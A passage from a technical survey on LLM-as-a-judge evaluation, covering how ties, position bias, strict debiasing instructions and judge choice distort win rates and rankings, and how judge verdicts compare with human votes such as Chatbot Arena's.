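The decisive win rate stayed at 60% in the table because the judge was as likely to follow position on an easy prompt as on a hard one. Real judges follow position more when the answers are close. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) had four small open-weight models choose the more relevant of two passages for a search query. Human assessors had already graded the passages. The models had no tie option, so a pair counted as a tie when a model chose different passages in the two orders.

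Tie rates ranged from 24% to 45% and were higher when the passages' grades were closer. Even when one passage was among the best and the other was irrelevant, the verdicts contradicted each other in nearly a third of cases. The models ordered 50% to 61% of all pairs correctly, but 85% to 93% of the pairs on which they were consistent. In about three quarters of the contradictory cases, the model assigned more than 95% probability to its choice in both orders, so its confidence did not reveal the inconsistency.

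If close pairs tie more often, dropping ties gives the clear pairs extra weight. Suppose a test has 400 clear prompts and 600 close ones, and the judge chooses by position on 80% of the close prompts and none of the clear ones. Method A should win 240 of the clear prompts and 300 of the close ones, while Method B should win 200 and 340, so each should win 540 of the 1,000 prompts.

| | True win rate | Recorded wins/ties/losses | Half-tie win rate | Decisive win rate |
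|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 54.0% | 300/480/220 | 54.0% | 57.7% |
| Method B | 54.0% | 268/480/252 | 50.8% | 51.5% |

Dropping ties nearly doubles A's advantage, from 4.0 points above 50% to 7.7, and cuts B's to 1.5. The two methods are equally good, but their win rates differ by about six points because A gained its advantage on prompts that the judge could decide. Training that repairs a few obvious failures would resemble A, and training that slightly improves many answers would resemble B. Counting each tie as half a win gives the right win rate for A, because the preferences hidden by its ties split evenly, but gives too low a rate for B.

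### Equal scores and unreadable outputs

Ties from equal scores matter most in best-of-N selection, where a system writes several answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 gave a score out of 100 to each of four answers to 5,000 prompts. It tied 66.5% of pairs, while the benchmark's reference scores tied only 16.1%. Picking the answer with the highest GPT-5 score, with ties broken at random, achieved 21.0% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved.

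The direct comparisons mentioned earlier, which left only 3.9% of pairs tied, included 3,662 pairs that GPT-5 had marked equally although their reference scores differed. Direct comparison named a winner in 97.9% of these pairs and was right 78.5% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% when the gap in reference scores was small to 94.1% when it was large. GPT-5 could therefore detect most of the differences that its marks did not show. However, in a stricter test with four candidates and every pair compared, direct comparison selected worse answers than single marks did.

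*LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) gives further evidence that equal marks can hide real differences. A judge gave equal marks to 49.1% of pairs of different outputs in one collection of tables and 37.5% in another. Even among pairs with a measurable gap in accuracy, the figures were 42.2% and 23.6%. *TrustJudge* (2025) uses a finer scale and the probabilities the judge assigns to each mark, so exact ties are rare. A low tie rate under this method does not show that the judge can tell the answers apart, because a difference of a tenth of a mark may be noise.

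Unreadable judge outputs are usually a smaller source of ties. *LaoBench* (2025) asks the judge once more and records a tie if the output is still unreadable, to avoid favouring either side. This is roughly neutral if failures are random. Suppose the tested method would truly win 60% of prompts and lose 40%. Random failures on 10% of prompts would change the result to 54% wins, 10% ties and 36% losses, and the half-tie win rate would fall only from 60% to 59%. If the failures all fell on prompts that the method would have won, perhaps because its long answers leave the judge too little room to finish, the result would be 50% wins, 10% ties and 40% losses, and the half-tie win rate would fall to 55%. Counting unreadable outputs separately for each method would reveal the problem.

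### Strict instructions can turn real differences into ties

Instructions that correct a judge's bias can also make it declare more ties. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) studied the tendency to favour answers that display sources. They built 200 pairs of answers with the same content, adding features such as source labels and citation markers to one answer in each pair. Under plain instructions, GPT-5.5 chose the cited version 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Strict instructions to ignore citations turned all of these verdicts into ties, which is the correct result for identical content.

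To measure the downside of such instructions, the researchers tested five levels of strictness on pairs that did differ in quality. In 100 pairs with a moderate quality gap, both answers reached the right conclusion, but the cited answer left out or weakened a step in the supporting evidence. Two annotators, who did not know which answer was expected to win, both preferred the plain answer in 91 of these pairs. The table gives the percentage of verdicts for the better, plain answer. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

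| Judge | Plain request | Warning about citations | Ignore citations | Correctness first | Tie if conclusions match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 91.0 | 71.5 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5 | 96.5 | 82.5 | 79.0 | 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5 | 97.5 | 89.5 | 90.0 | 25.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100.0 | 99.5 | 97.0 | 43.0 | 52.0 |

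We can learn little about the judges' ability from the last column, because the strictest instructions require a tie on these pairs. The "correctness first" column is more informative. Under those instructions, the judge was supposed to separate equally correct answers by how complete their support was, yet Claude tied in 28.5% of its verdicts and Gemma in 57.0%. Claude's ties were also only weakly related to human uncertainty. Of the 42 pairs it tied, only about five were among the nine that people had tied, and we would expect about four by chance.

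Under the plain request, the judges chose the better answer on these pairs almost every time, so there was no bias to remove. The bias did harm on another 100 pairs with a slight gap, where GPT-5.5 chose the worse, cited answer 50.5% of the time. A simple warning cut this rate to zero for GPT-5.5, Claude and DeepSeek. On the moderate-gap pairs, the warning did not reduce GPT-5.5's accuracy, but it lowered that of the other two by about three points each. For these three judges, the mildest instruction gave most of the benefit, while the stricter ones did most of the damage.

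Zhao and colleagues distinguish three meanings of a tie. A tie is correct if the two answers have the same content. It is calibrated if people also mostly declare ties or disagree with one another, because it then reflects real uncertainty about which answer is better. If people agree that one answer is better, a tie means that the judge has lost resolution. Telling these cases apart requires human labels, because the tie rate alone is not enough.

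A two-step procedure can avoid this loss. The judge first reduced each answer to a record of its claims and supporting evidence, then compared the records. This brought the share of correct verdicts on moderate-gap pairs back to between 96.5% and 100%, at more than five times the cost. The first step explicitly notes missing support, so it may already do part of the judging. The researchers also built the pairs from templates, and real answers differ in less regular ways. Even so, a preference-alignment method that mainly makes explanations more complete could lose much of its measured advantage under a judge with strict instructions.

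### What human ties signify

If ties mark small differences in quality, they should be more common between closely matched models. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, found this pattern in Chatbot Arena votes. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, the median tie rate was 11.4% overall and 21.1% for pairs whose decisive win rate was within ten points of 50%. Across all the pairs, the correlation between the tie rate and the size of the lead was −0.575.

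Lee then recalculated the leads, treating ties in three ways. The table shows the lead at the tenth percentile, which represents a closely matched pair, and the number of votes needed to detect it.

| Treatment of ties | Distance from 50% | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 13.3 points | 186 |
| Count half for each side | 10.5 points | 300 |
| Count them all against one model | 9.3 points | 385 |

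The paper's formula for 90% power gives lower figures (149, 239 and 304) in nearly the same proportions. Both sets of figures overstate how many extra votes are needed when ties count as half a win, because the formula assumes that every vote is a win or a loss, and results that include half-points vary less. Counting ties this way shrinks a lead from 13.3 points to 10.5 when 21% of votes are ties. At that rate, dropping ties takes about 235 votes to get the required 186 decisive ones, and counting them as half also takes about 235 with the correct variance. Choosing between these two methods therefore changes the size of the reported lead much more than the strength of the evidence for it. Counting every tie against one model does change the evidence, because it adds losses that nobody recorded.

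Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, argue that a draw is weak evidence that two models are equally strong. Even models of different strength can both answer an easy question well, and they tend to give the same answer to a factual one, so draws should depend mainly on the question. Rating systems such as Elo, which comes from chess, treat a draw as evidence of equality and move the two ratings closer together.

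The researchers tested their argument on three collections of Arena votes, in which 30% to 40% of results were draws. They updated the models' ratings only after wins and losses, then predicted later votes, including draws. Average accuracy rose by 0.5% to 3.0% in relative terms, depending on the rating system. Leaving out the same number of votes at random did not help. They also had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the least subjective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had almost no effect on how often they drew, though draws were slightly less common among the most unequal pairs.

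The improvement in prediction is small, so it supports the argument only weakly. If draws occur at a similar rate whatever the ratings, including them adds noise and brings the ratings closer together, but in the long run it need not change their order. The finding about rating gaps also conflicts with Lee's, though the two studies may have counted draws differently. Arena voters can choose "tie" or "both are bad", and the draw rate of 30% to 40% probably includes both, since it is far above Lee's 11.4%.

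In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while the share of ties did not change. The share of "both are bad" votes rose even among votes by the same person on the same pair. The stronger model's share of decisive votes did not change in 2024. Chen and colleagues conclude that voters raised their standards as they got used to better models.

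This drift can change a win rate even when neither model has changed. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Ignoring other ties, that rise would lower the raw win rate of a model that wins 70% of decisive votes from 59.2% to 53.7%. *CoArena* (2026), a platform for comparing AI agents, records "both unacceptable" as a separate label but counts it as a tie in its ratings. The separate label lets analysts look for drift, but drift can still affect the ratings.

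Ties depend on more than the question. With the same prompts, judge and reference model, Huang and Galatolo recorded far more ties for ordinary DPO than for CA-ZODPO. Ordinary DPO may have changed the SFT model's answers less, leaving the judge more near-identical pairs. Unlike ties caused by easy questions, which affect all methods similarly, ties caused by resemblance to the reference model affect some methods more than others.

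### Giving ties their own parameter

The Bradley–Terry model has no place for ties, so analysts often add half of each tie to both models' wins. Two older extensions give ties a parameter of their own. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) writes them in terms of strengths π, where π equals e^β in the earlier notation. In the Davidson model:

P(*i* wins) = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ* + ν√(π*ᵢ*π*ⱼ*))

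P(tie) = ν√(π*ᵢ*π*ⱼ*) / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ* + ν√(π*ᵢ*π*ⱼ*))

The parameter ν describes how common ties are, as Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019) explain in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*. Changing it leaves the ratio of wins to losses at π*ᵢ*/π*ⱼ*. In the Rao–Kupper model:

P(*i* wins) = π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + κπ*ⱼ*)

P(*j* wins) = π*ⱼ* / (κπ*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)

The remaining probability goes to ties. In the model with κ, the judge declares a tie when the difference it senses between two items is below a threshold set by κ, an idea described in *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014). *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) notes that both models reduce to Bradley–Terry when ties are impossible (ν = 0 or κ = 1).

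Suppose two models' strengths are in the ratio 3 to 2, so that the stronger wins 60% of the time without ties. The Davidson model then reproduces the results of both position-following judges above, giving 48/20/32 with ν = 0.51 and 30/50/20 with ν = 2.04. The Rao–Kupper model gives about 50/19/31 with κ = 1.5 and 33/48/18 with κ = 3. This increase in κ raises the stronger model's decisive win rate from 62% to 65%, because the narrowest differences become ties first. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) formally describes the Davidson model as separating whether there is a tie from who wins, and the Rao–Kupper model as linking the two.

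*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) applies both models to chatbot rankings as alternatives to counting a tie as half a win. *CoArena* uses half-wins and describes the extra parameter as worthwhile when ties are frequent enough to estimate it. The choice may not affect the ranking. If a study compares every pair equally often, the Davidson model gives the same ranking as half-win counting.

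A single tie parameter may also fit preference-alignment results badly. In the Davidson model, this parameter, ν, equals the tie percentage divided by the geometric mean of the win and loss percentages. Huang and Galatolo's results give 1.17 for CA-ZODPO against the SFT model and 2.49 for ordinary DPO. A separate parameter for each judge can account for a judge that declares more ties in general, but not for one that declares more ties with one method than with another.

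### Reading the four summaries when tie rates differ

The four summaries support different conclusions when one judge ties much more often than another.

| Summary | What it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | How often the judge recorded a clear win | Comparisons between judges or methods with different tie rates |
| Half-tie win rate | Which side leads, and the expected result if a coin toss settled each tie | The size of the quality gap, because ties pull the figure towards 50% |
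| Decisive win rate | How strongly the judge favours one side on the prompts it decides | A claim about all prompts when ties are more common on close pairs |
| Net margin | The same ranking as the half-tie win rate, expressed as a share of all prompts | The size of the quality gap, for the same reason |

The decisive win rate is also based on fewer verdicts. With 500 prompts and a decisive win rate of 60%, the standard error is about 2.4 points for a judge that calls 20% of comparisons ties and 3.1 points for one that calls 50% ties. Two judges can therefore differ by several points by chance.

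The full triple also shows whether the ties could change which method comes out ahead. If a better judge settled every tie and left the other verdicts alone, the tested method's win rate would fall between W and W + T. That range is 48% to 68% for 48/20/32 and 30% to 80% for 30/50/20. Both ranges include 50%, so settling the ties could reverse either result. For 55/20/25 the range is 55% to 75%, so the tested method would stay ahead however the ties were settled.

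## Studies that compare judges with human votes

Human votes are an outside check on a judge's win rates and rankings. Two studies from 2023 encouraged the belief that a model judge would rank methods correctly even when its win rates were wrong. Later studies tested many more judges and found that only some of them do.

### Two results from 2023

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator in which language models replace the crowdworkers who normally supply preference data. They wanted researchers to be able to develop alignment methods cheaply in simulation, so they had to show that real people would rank the methods in the same order. They compared each system's answers to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model. A pool of 13 simulated judges, made from several models and prompts, picked the better answer in one version of the comparison, and crowdworkers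 picked it in the other.

| System | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best of 1,024 answers | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT, 52,000 examples | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT, 10,000 examples | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B | 11.3% | 6.5% |

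PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm widely used for RLHF. Expert iteration trains a model on its own highest-scoring answers, and binary FeedME trains it on the preferred answer from each comparison.

The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.98, although individual win rates differ by up to nine points. Only two of the 45 pairs of models are ordered differently. Most pairs are easy to order because the models range from an untuned 7-billion-parameter model to GPT-4. Among the six models that the researchers trained themselves, the correlation is 0.94, with one of 15 pairs reversed.

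That pair consists of the two SFT models. The simulated judges preferred the one with more training examples by 2.5 points, and people preferred the other by 3.6 points. Each gap has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so chance could explain the disagreement. In the other reversal, which looks more serious, the simulated judges put ChatGPT 14.6 points ahead of PPO, while people put PPO 2.2 points ahead. Dubois and colleagues suggest that PPO did well because they had told ChatGPT to keep its answers under 1,000 characters, and both people and the simulated judges preferred longer answers.

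However, the two columns show different PPO models. For the methods that learn from comparisons, the researchers trained the models in the simulated column on simulated preferences and those in the human column on human preferences. A later experiment helps separate the effect of the training feedback from that of the evaluator. People also judged a PPO model trained on simulated feedback, apparently the one in the table, and gave it a win rate of 43%, below ChatGPT's 52.9%. Changing only the evaluator therefore leaves ChatGPT ahead, so the reversal seems to come from the change in training feedback.

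Despite the correlation, the simulated judges and people in the same experiment disagreed about whether PPO training on simulated feedback helped. The model's win rate rose from 36.7% to 46.8% with the simulated judges, but went from 44% to 43% with people. Its training labels came from the same pool of simulated judges that evaluated it, with random errors added. A PPO model trained on more consistent feedback from a single GPT-4 prompt had a human win rate of 50%.

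The single GPT-4 prompt and the pool of 13 each agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, and a fourth crowdworker agreed with that majority 66% of the time. Despite having the same agreement rate as the pool, the single prompt was a worse guide to the order of methods. When the researchers used it for both training and evaluation, picking the best of 1,024 answers came out far ahead of PPO. PPO was ahead when humans provided both the feedback and the evaluation.

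*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), published the same year, reports a smaller check. It compared three systems' summaries of Reddit posts with those of a PPO model at its best setting, in which the model always picks the most probable next word. One of the three systems was the same PPO model at a much more random setting. Two GPT-4 prompts asked which summary covered the important points better, and the second also asked which was more concise.

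| Judge | DPO | SFT | PPO, random setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, simple prompt | 47% | 27% | 13% |
| GPT-4, concise prompt | 54% | 32% | 12% |
| Human raters | 58% | 43% | 17% |

All three rows rank the systems in the same order, even though the win rates for SFT differ by up to 16 points. This ranking was easy to reproduce because the researchers had deliberately chosen systems of different quality, and the human win rates are 15 and 26 points apart. It was harder to establish whether DPO beat PPO at its best setting. DPO won more than half of the comparisons when judged by people or with the concise prompt, but 47% with the simple prompt. With 272 human responses for DPO, the standard error is about three points, so 47% is compatible with a draw.

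On the DPO summaries, the judge agreed with people slightly more often with the simple prompt than with the concise one (70% against 67%), but the simple prompt gave a win rate further from the human one. With the simple prompt, the judge's errors must have favored one side more heavily, so fewer of them cancelled out in the win rate.

### Good verdicts and good rankings

Two larger studies from 2025 examined this difference directly. In *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, Gao, Liu and colleagues tested 12 judge models in three ways. First, they measured how often each judge picked the same answer as a person across several datasets. Second, they combined each judge's verdicts on one of these datasets, AlpacaFarm, into a ranking of 22 systems and compared it with the ranking from human verdicts on the same answers. Third, they had the judges rank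 18 other systems and compared the results with Chatbot Arena's ranking. The judges that came close to the human ranking on AlpacaFarm were mostly the ones that matched Chatbot Arena, despite the different systems and prompts. The judges that best matched individual human verdicts on AlpacaFarm were often different ones, even though both AlpacaFarm tests used the same answers.

The quality of the rankings varied widely between judges. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, the Spearman correlation with Chatbot Arena ranged from 0.94 for GPT-4o to 0.28 for an early Mistral 7B. On AlpacaEval, whose 805 prompts are easier, it ranged from 0.91 for GPT-4 Turbo to −0.13 for Llama 2 7B, which did worse than random ordering. For some judges, the correlation also depended heavily on the prompt set. Llama 3.1 70B scored at least 0.90 on both sets, while Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.84 on Arena-Hard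 and less than 0.50 on AlpacaEval.

Gao and colleagues then kept the judges and prompts fixed and counted only pairs of systems with similar Arena ratings. They left out pairs whose ratings had overlapping confidence intervals, so the human votes gave a clear order for every remaining pair. Agreement with the human votes fell sharply for almost every judge. With GPT-4o as the judge on AlpacaEval, counting only systems up to about 40 Arena points apart lowered Kendall's tau by 0.25, which means one more pair in eight was in the wrong order. On the usual Elo scale, a 40-point lead corresponds to winning about 56% of decisive votes. Many alignment papers report gaps of about that size or smaller.

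Gera and colleagues tested 48 set-ups, made up of ten language models that were each asked for judgments in four ways, plus eight reward models. Agreement with the human ranking also varied widely here, from a tau of 0.36 to 0.83. Judges that did better on RewardBench, which tests single verdicts, did not always rank systems better. Some reward models with 8 billion parameters ranked systems about as well as much larger language models.

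How the judge was asked to rate answers mattered nearly as much as which model was the judge. Mistral Large had a tau of 0.81 when it gave each answer one of five labels, from "Very Bad" to "Very Good". When the researchers asked it whether the answer was good and used the probability of "yes" as the score, its tau fell to 0.37. GPT-4o did best when it compared each answer with one from a reference model, while GPT-4o-mini did best with marks out of 100. On average, marks and labels gave better rankings than comparisons. The comparisons used a five-level verdict, which Gao and colleagues found almost always did worse than a simple choice between two answers, so this result may not contradict the usual advice to compare answers directly.

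Gera and colleagues also tested whether judges with accurate win rates rank systems accurately. A judge's tau correlated at 0.96 with how often it picked the right winner between two systems, but only at −0.19 with the squared error of its win rates, so the size of that error was only weakly related to ranking quality. GPT-4o, for example, had a tau of 0.77 both with marks out of 100 and with the five labels, but the labels exaggerated the gaps between systems much more. According to the paper's fitted curves, a human win rate of 60% would become about 65% with marks and 74% with labels.

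Bias towards particular systems does more harm than stretching. In Gera and colleagues' data, a judge's bias varied from system to system with a standard deviation of 6 to 14 percentage points, and it was about 8 points even for the judges that ranked systems best. These judges could still rank 63 systems well because many were much further apart than that. Bias probably varies less between two DPO variants of one model, because they share much of their style, but if it varied as much, it could easily decide which came first. Judges did not consistently favour their own answers. Llama 3 70B overrated itself by 9 to 15 points in three of its four set-ups, while GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Large showed no significant self-preference in any.

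### A preregistered test with five judges

By 2026, many researchers accepted that judges could disagree with people on single answers and still rank systems correctly. Han and Kim's *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, from November 2026, tested this belief as a preregistered hypothesis, with the criteria, prompt, sample and analysis code fixed before the main data came in. The hypothesis would hold if the judges' median kappa with human votes was below 0.6 and their median tau was above 0.8.

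The data came from Chatbot Arena votes cast between April and July 2025. Han and Kim kept only first votes on single-turn conversations in which the voter chose a winner. They selected nine systems that formed 33 pairs with enough votes, and used 4,000 of these conversations for the main results. Five judges saw the same prompts and answers as the voters, in both orders. A system won if the judge picked it both times, and every other outcome counted as a tie. The last column of the table gives the number of pairs, out of 36, that the judge and the voters ranked in opposite order.

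| Judge | Kappa | Tau | Tie rate | Reversed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 0.889 | 14.9% | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 0.889 | 17.5% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 0.667 | 13.3% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 0.667 | 11.6% | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 0.167 | 22.1% | 15 |

The median kappa was 0.217, low enough to fit the hypothesis, but the median tau of 0.667 was too low, so the hypothesis failed. It would have failed even without Luna, because the median tau for the other four judges was still too low at 0.778. Results were similar for English and non-English prompts.

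Every voter in the sample had chosen a winner, so every tie by a judge counted as a disagreement, and the kappas are lower than they would be in a study that kept human ties. This cannot explain the ranking of the judges, because Opus declared the fewest ties and still had a lower kappa than Haiku or Flash-Lite. Nearly all the ties came from verdicts that changed when the answers swapped places. The judges declared a tie in both orders on at most about 1% of battles. When the researchers ran about 500 battles three times, Flash-Lite gave the same final verdict each time, so its ties came from the order of the answers and not from random variation between runs.

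With only nine systems, tau alone can't show why a ranking is wrong. Han and Kim simulated judges with the same tie and agreement rates as the real ones but with randomly placed errors, and each real judge's tau fell within the simulated range. But a closer look at the verdicts shows that many of the real judges' errors were not random.

### Which systems each judge favoured

Han and Kim compared each judge's scores with the voters' scores for each provider's systems, counting a tie as half a win. A positive number in the table means the judge gave those systems more points than the voters did.

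| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | −15.9 | −19.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | −15.4 | −16.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −6.6 | −3.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −12.5 | −14.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | −10.5 | −6.2 |

Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own providers' systems, as the Arena team also found for most judges in a separate analysis. Haiku disfavoured its own provider's systems, and Luna strongly favoured Anthropic's systems over those of its developer, OpenAI.

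The table also helps explain the rankings. Flash-Lite and Opus both differed from the voters by about 11 points on average across the five providers, but Flash-Lite reversed two pairs and Opus reversed six. Voters placed the four systems from Google and OpenAI at the top and Anthropic's three at the bottom. Flash-Lite and Haiku raised the top group and lowered the bottom one, which exaggerated the voters' ranking but mostly preserved it. Luna lowered the top group and raised the bottom one. Opus and Sonnet both moved Claude Opus 4 from seventh place to fourth. That move alone accounts for at least three of the six pairs each of them reversed.

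Some exaggeration is expected because noise in individual votes pulls human win rates towards 50%. Flash-Lite's apparent preference for Google may therefore partly reflect the fact that voters rated Google's systems highly. This does not explain the preferences of Opus and Sonnet, which favoured systems that voters had ranked last.

### Why the larger judges agreed less with voters

Opus and Sonnet, the larger models, had lower kappas and taus than Haiku. Han and Kim suggest, but did not test, that larger models may use different criteria from casual voters, such as giving more weight to correctness and less to presentation. The preference for Anthropic's systems is another possible explanation, although that preference could itself result from different criteria.

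The judges also used different reasoning settings. Opus and Sonnet reasoned briefly before answering, Flash-Lite used a minimal reasoning setting, and Haiku and Luna had reasoning turned off. Differences between the larger and smaller Claude models could therefore come from reasoning as well as size. Luna's poor result may partly come from having reasoning turned off, but that setting cannot harm every judge, since Haiku did well with it.

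### When a second provider gives the same result

Researchers without human labels often repeat an evaluation with a judge from another provider. Han and Kim tested this practice on the 23 pairs of systems for which human votes showed a statistically significant winner. For each judge, they counted how many significant winners it found and how many matched the human winner. A conclusion is replicated when two judges find a significant result in the same direction.

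| Judge or pair of judges | Conclusions reached, out of 23 | Conclusions matching the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 23 | 22 (96%) |
| Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 (96%) |
| Sonnet | 19 | 17 (89%) |
| Opus | 17 | 15 (88%) |
| Luna | 14 | 7 (50%) |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 (96%) |
| Haiku and Luna | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| Flash-Lite and Luna | 8 | 7 (88%) |

The replicated conclusions in the last three rows were right 90% of the time on average, compared with 80% for Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna used alone. The preregistered hypothesis that replication improves accuracy therefore held, but the whole improvement came from filtering out Luna's mistakes. Combining Haiku and Flash-Lite did not improve accuracy because each made only one mistake, and it was the same one. Adding Luna to either of them left 15 of the 23 comparisons without a conclusion, and the remaining conclusions were slightly less accurate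 than those of the better judge alone.

A researcher who sees two judges agree cannot tell which of these cases applies. If the judges disagree, at least one of them differs from the voters or lacks enough data. A majority vote of all five judges had a tau of 0.778, lower than that of Haiku or Flash-Lite alone.

Han and Kim also drew repeated samples of 25, 50 and 100 battles for each pair to see how many verdicts a judge needs. With 25 verdicts, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably found the human winner on 22 of the 23 pairs. Human votes needed samples of at least 50 on 8 of the pairs, since one judge's verdicts vary less than the votes of many different people. Sonnet failed to find the human winner reliably at any of these sample sizes on 6 pairs, Opus on 8 and Luna on 16. Replacing these three judges would probably help more than collecting more verdicts from them.

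When Haiku, Flash-Lite and Luna all picked a winner, all three disagreed with the voter on 15.8% of battles. If their disagreements had been independent, this would have happened on 3.5%. The judges may share a bias, but a simpler possible explanation is that some voters picked answers that most people would consider worse. Each battle has only one vote, and all competent judges will disagree with a vote like that. The three judges shared only one wrong conclusion about a pair of systems, which suggests that such votes cause much of the overlap.

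The study has other limits. The hypothesis about replication depends on one poor judge, and Han and Kim tested it with only one low-cost model from each provider. They had also preregistered a sixth judge, an open-weight model, but dropped it after seeing the results of the three Claude judges. They say they dropped it because they did not open the hosting account they needed, but the decision weakens the preregistration. The judges received their instructions in English, although 37% of the battles were in another identified language.

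### Why the results look so different

The correlation of 0.98 from 2023 and the median tau of 0.67 from 2026 seem to conflict partly because they are different statistics. Spearman's rho is usually higher than Kendall's tau for the same rankings. In Han and Kim's study, for example, a tau of 0.889 corresponds to a rho of 0.967. AlpacaFarm's two reversed pairs out of 45 give a tau of 0.91, close to the results for Haiku and Flash-Lite.

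How well judges appear to match human rankings also depends on whether a paper emphasises its best judges or its typical ones. The top score on Gera and colleagues' leaderboard is 0.83, but when they combined each set-up's scores with a Bradley–Terry model, the median tau was 0.73 and only eight of the 48 set-ups exceeded 0.80. That median would also have missed Han and Kim's threshold of 0.8 for the median judge. The two studies' findings are therefore more similar than their headline results suggest. Both found a few judges that match human rankings well, a larger group with moderate agreement and some that are nearly useless.

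The remaining differences have several possible causes. One is the choice of systems, since a wide range of quality raises rank correlations. The best evidence for this comes from Gao and colleagues, who changed only how close the systems were in quality. Another is the choice of judge. The best evidence for this comes from Han and Kim, whose five judges saw identical answers but had taus ranging from 0.17 to 0.89.

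The studies also differ in the human votes they use. Gera and colleagues compared their judges with a ranking based on about 300,000 votes on other prompts. Han and Kim used votes on the same answers that the judges saw, but they had only about 120 for each pair of systems, and ten of the 33 pairs had no significant winner. Voters may therefore have been nearly evenly split on some of the reversed pairs, which would lower tau even for a good judge. Opus, for example, reversed six pairs in the overall ranking but reached only two wrong conclusions on the 23 pairs with a significant human winner.

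More recent systems may be harder to rank. In tests by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 ranked 22 recent models by comparing them with a single reference model. Across different reference models, these rankings had an average tau of only 0.48 with Chatbot Arena's ranking, so about a quarter of pairs were in the wrong order. The same rankings had an average tau of 0.90 with DeepSeek-V3's own ranking from comparisons of all pairs of models, so using a single reference model explains little of the gap. The gap mostly reflects disagreement between the judge and the voters about the models, or differences in the prompts, since the benchmark contains difficult technical questions and creative writing, while the Arena ranking covers everything that visitors ask.

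These studies provide less evidence about preference alignment than their number suggests. The two from 2023 compare several training methods under both human and model judges, but the later ones mostly rank models from different developers. AlpacaFarm's correlation of 0.94 covers only six models, and its human win rates range from 37.9% to 55.1%. The win rates of two DPO variants usually differ by much less.

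### What human votes measure

All these studies treat human preferences as the standard, which is open to serious objection because a voter may choose an answer for being longer, better formatted or more confident, and may not notice that it is wrong. The crowdworkers in AlpacaFarm preferred longer answers, as the simulated judges did. Dubois and colleagues had also selected these workers, 16 of 34 applicants, for agreeing with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time, so the human standard partly reflected the researchers' taste.

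Haiku's higher agreement with Arena voters shows that its preferences are closer to theirs, not that it is more accurate than Opus. If Opus noticed errors that voters missed, its lower tau would be a sign of better judgment. Determining which judge is more accurate would require questions with known answers or experts to check the claims.

Brocai and Becker point out the same problem with their reading texts. Teachers judged which texts would be easier for students, but how easy a text seems to a teacher differs from how well students understand it. A judge that perfectly reproduced the teachers' ranking could still be wrong about which texts students understand better.

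The objection matters less when a method is meant to produce answers that users like, because votes measure that goal directly, though with noise. But when a paper uses a win rate as evidence that answers have become more accurate or safer, agreement with voters cannot validate the judge, and a judge that disagrees with them may be the better one.

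## Experiments that change the judge's size or version

Han and Kim's judges differed in developer, size and reasoning settings, so their results can't isolate the effect of any one of these. A cleaner experiment keeps the prompts and answers fixed and replaces a judge with a larger or newer one of the same family. Any change in the verdicts then comes from either the new judge or the variation that occurs when the same judge is rerun. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measured this variation by running two unchanged judges ten times on the same 80 prompts. About 3% of verdicts flipped for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 6% to 8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a new version that changes only a few per cent of verdicts may not judge differently from the old one.

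### What a larger judge gets right

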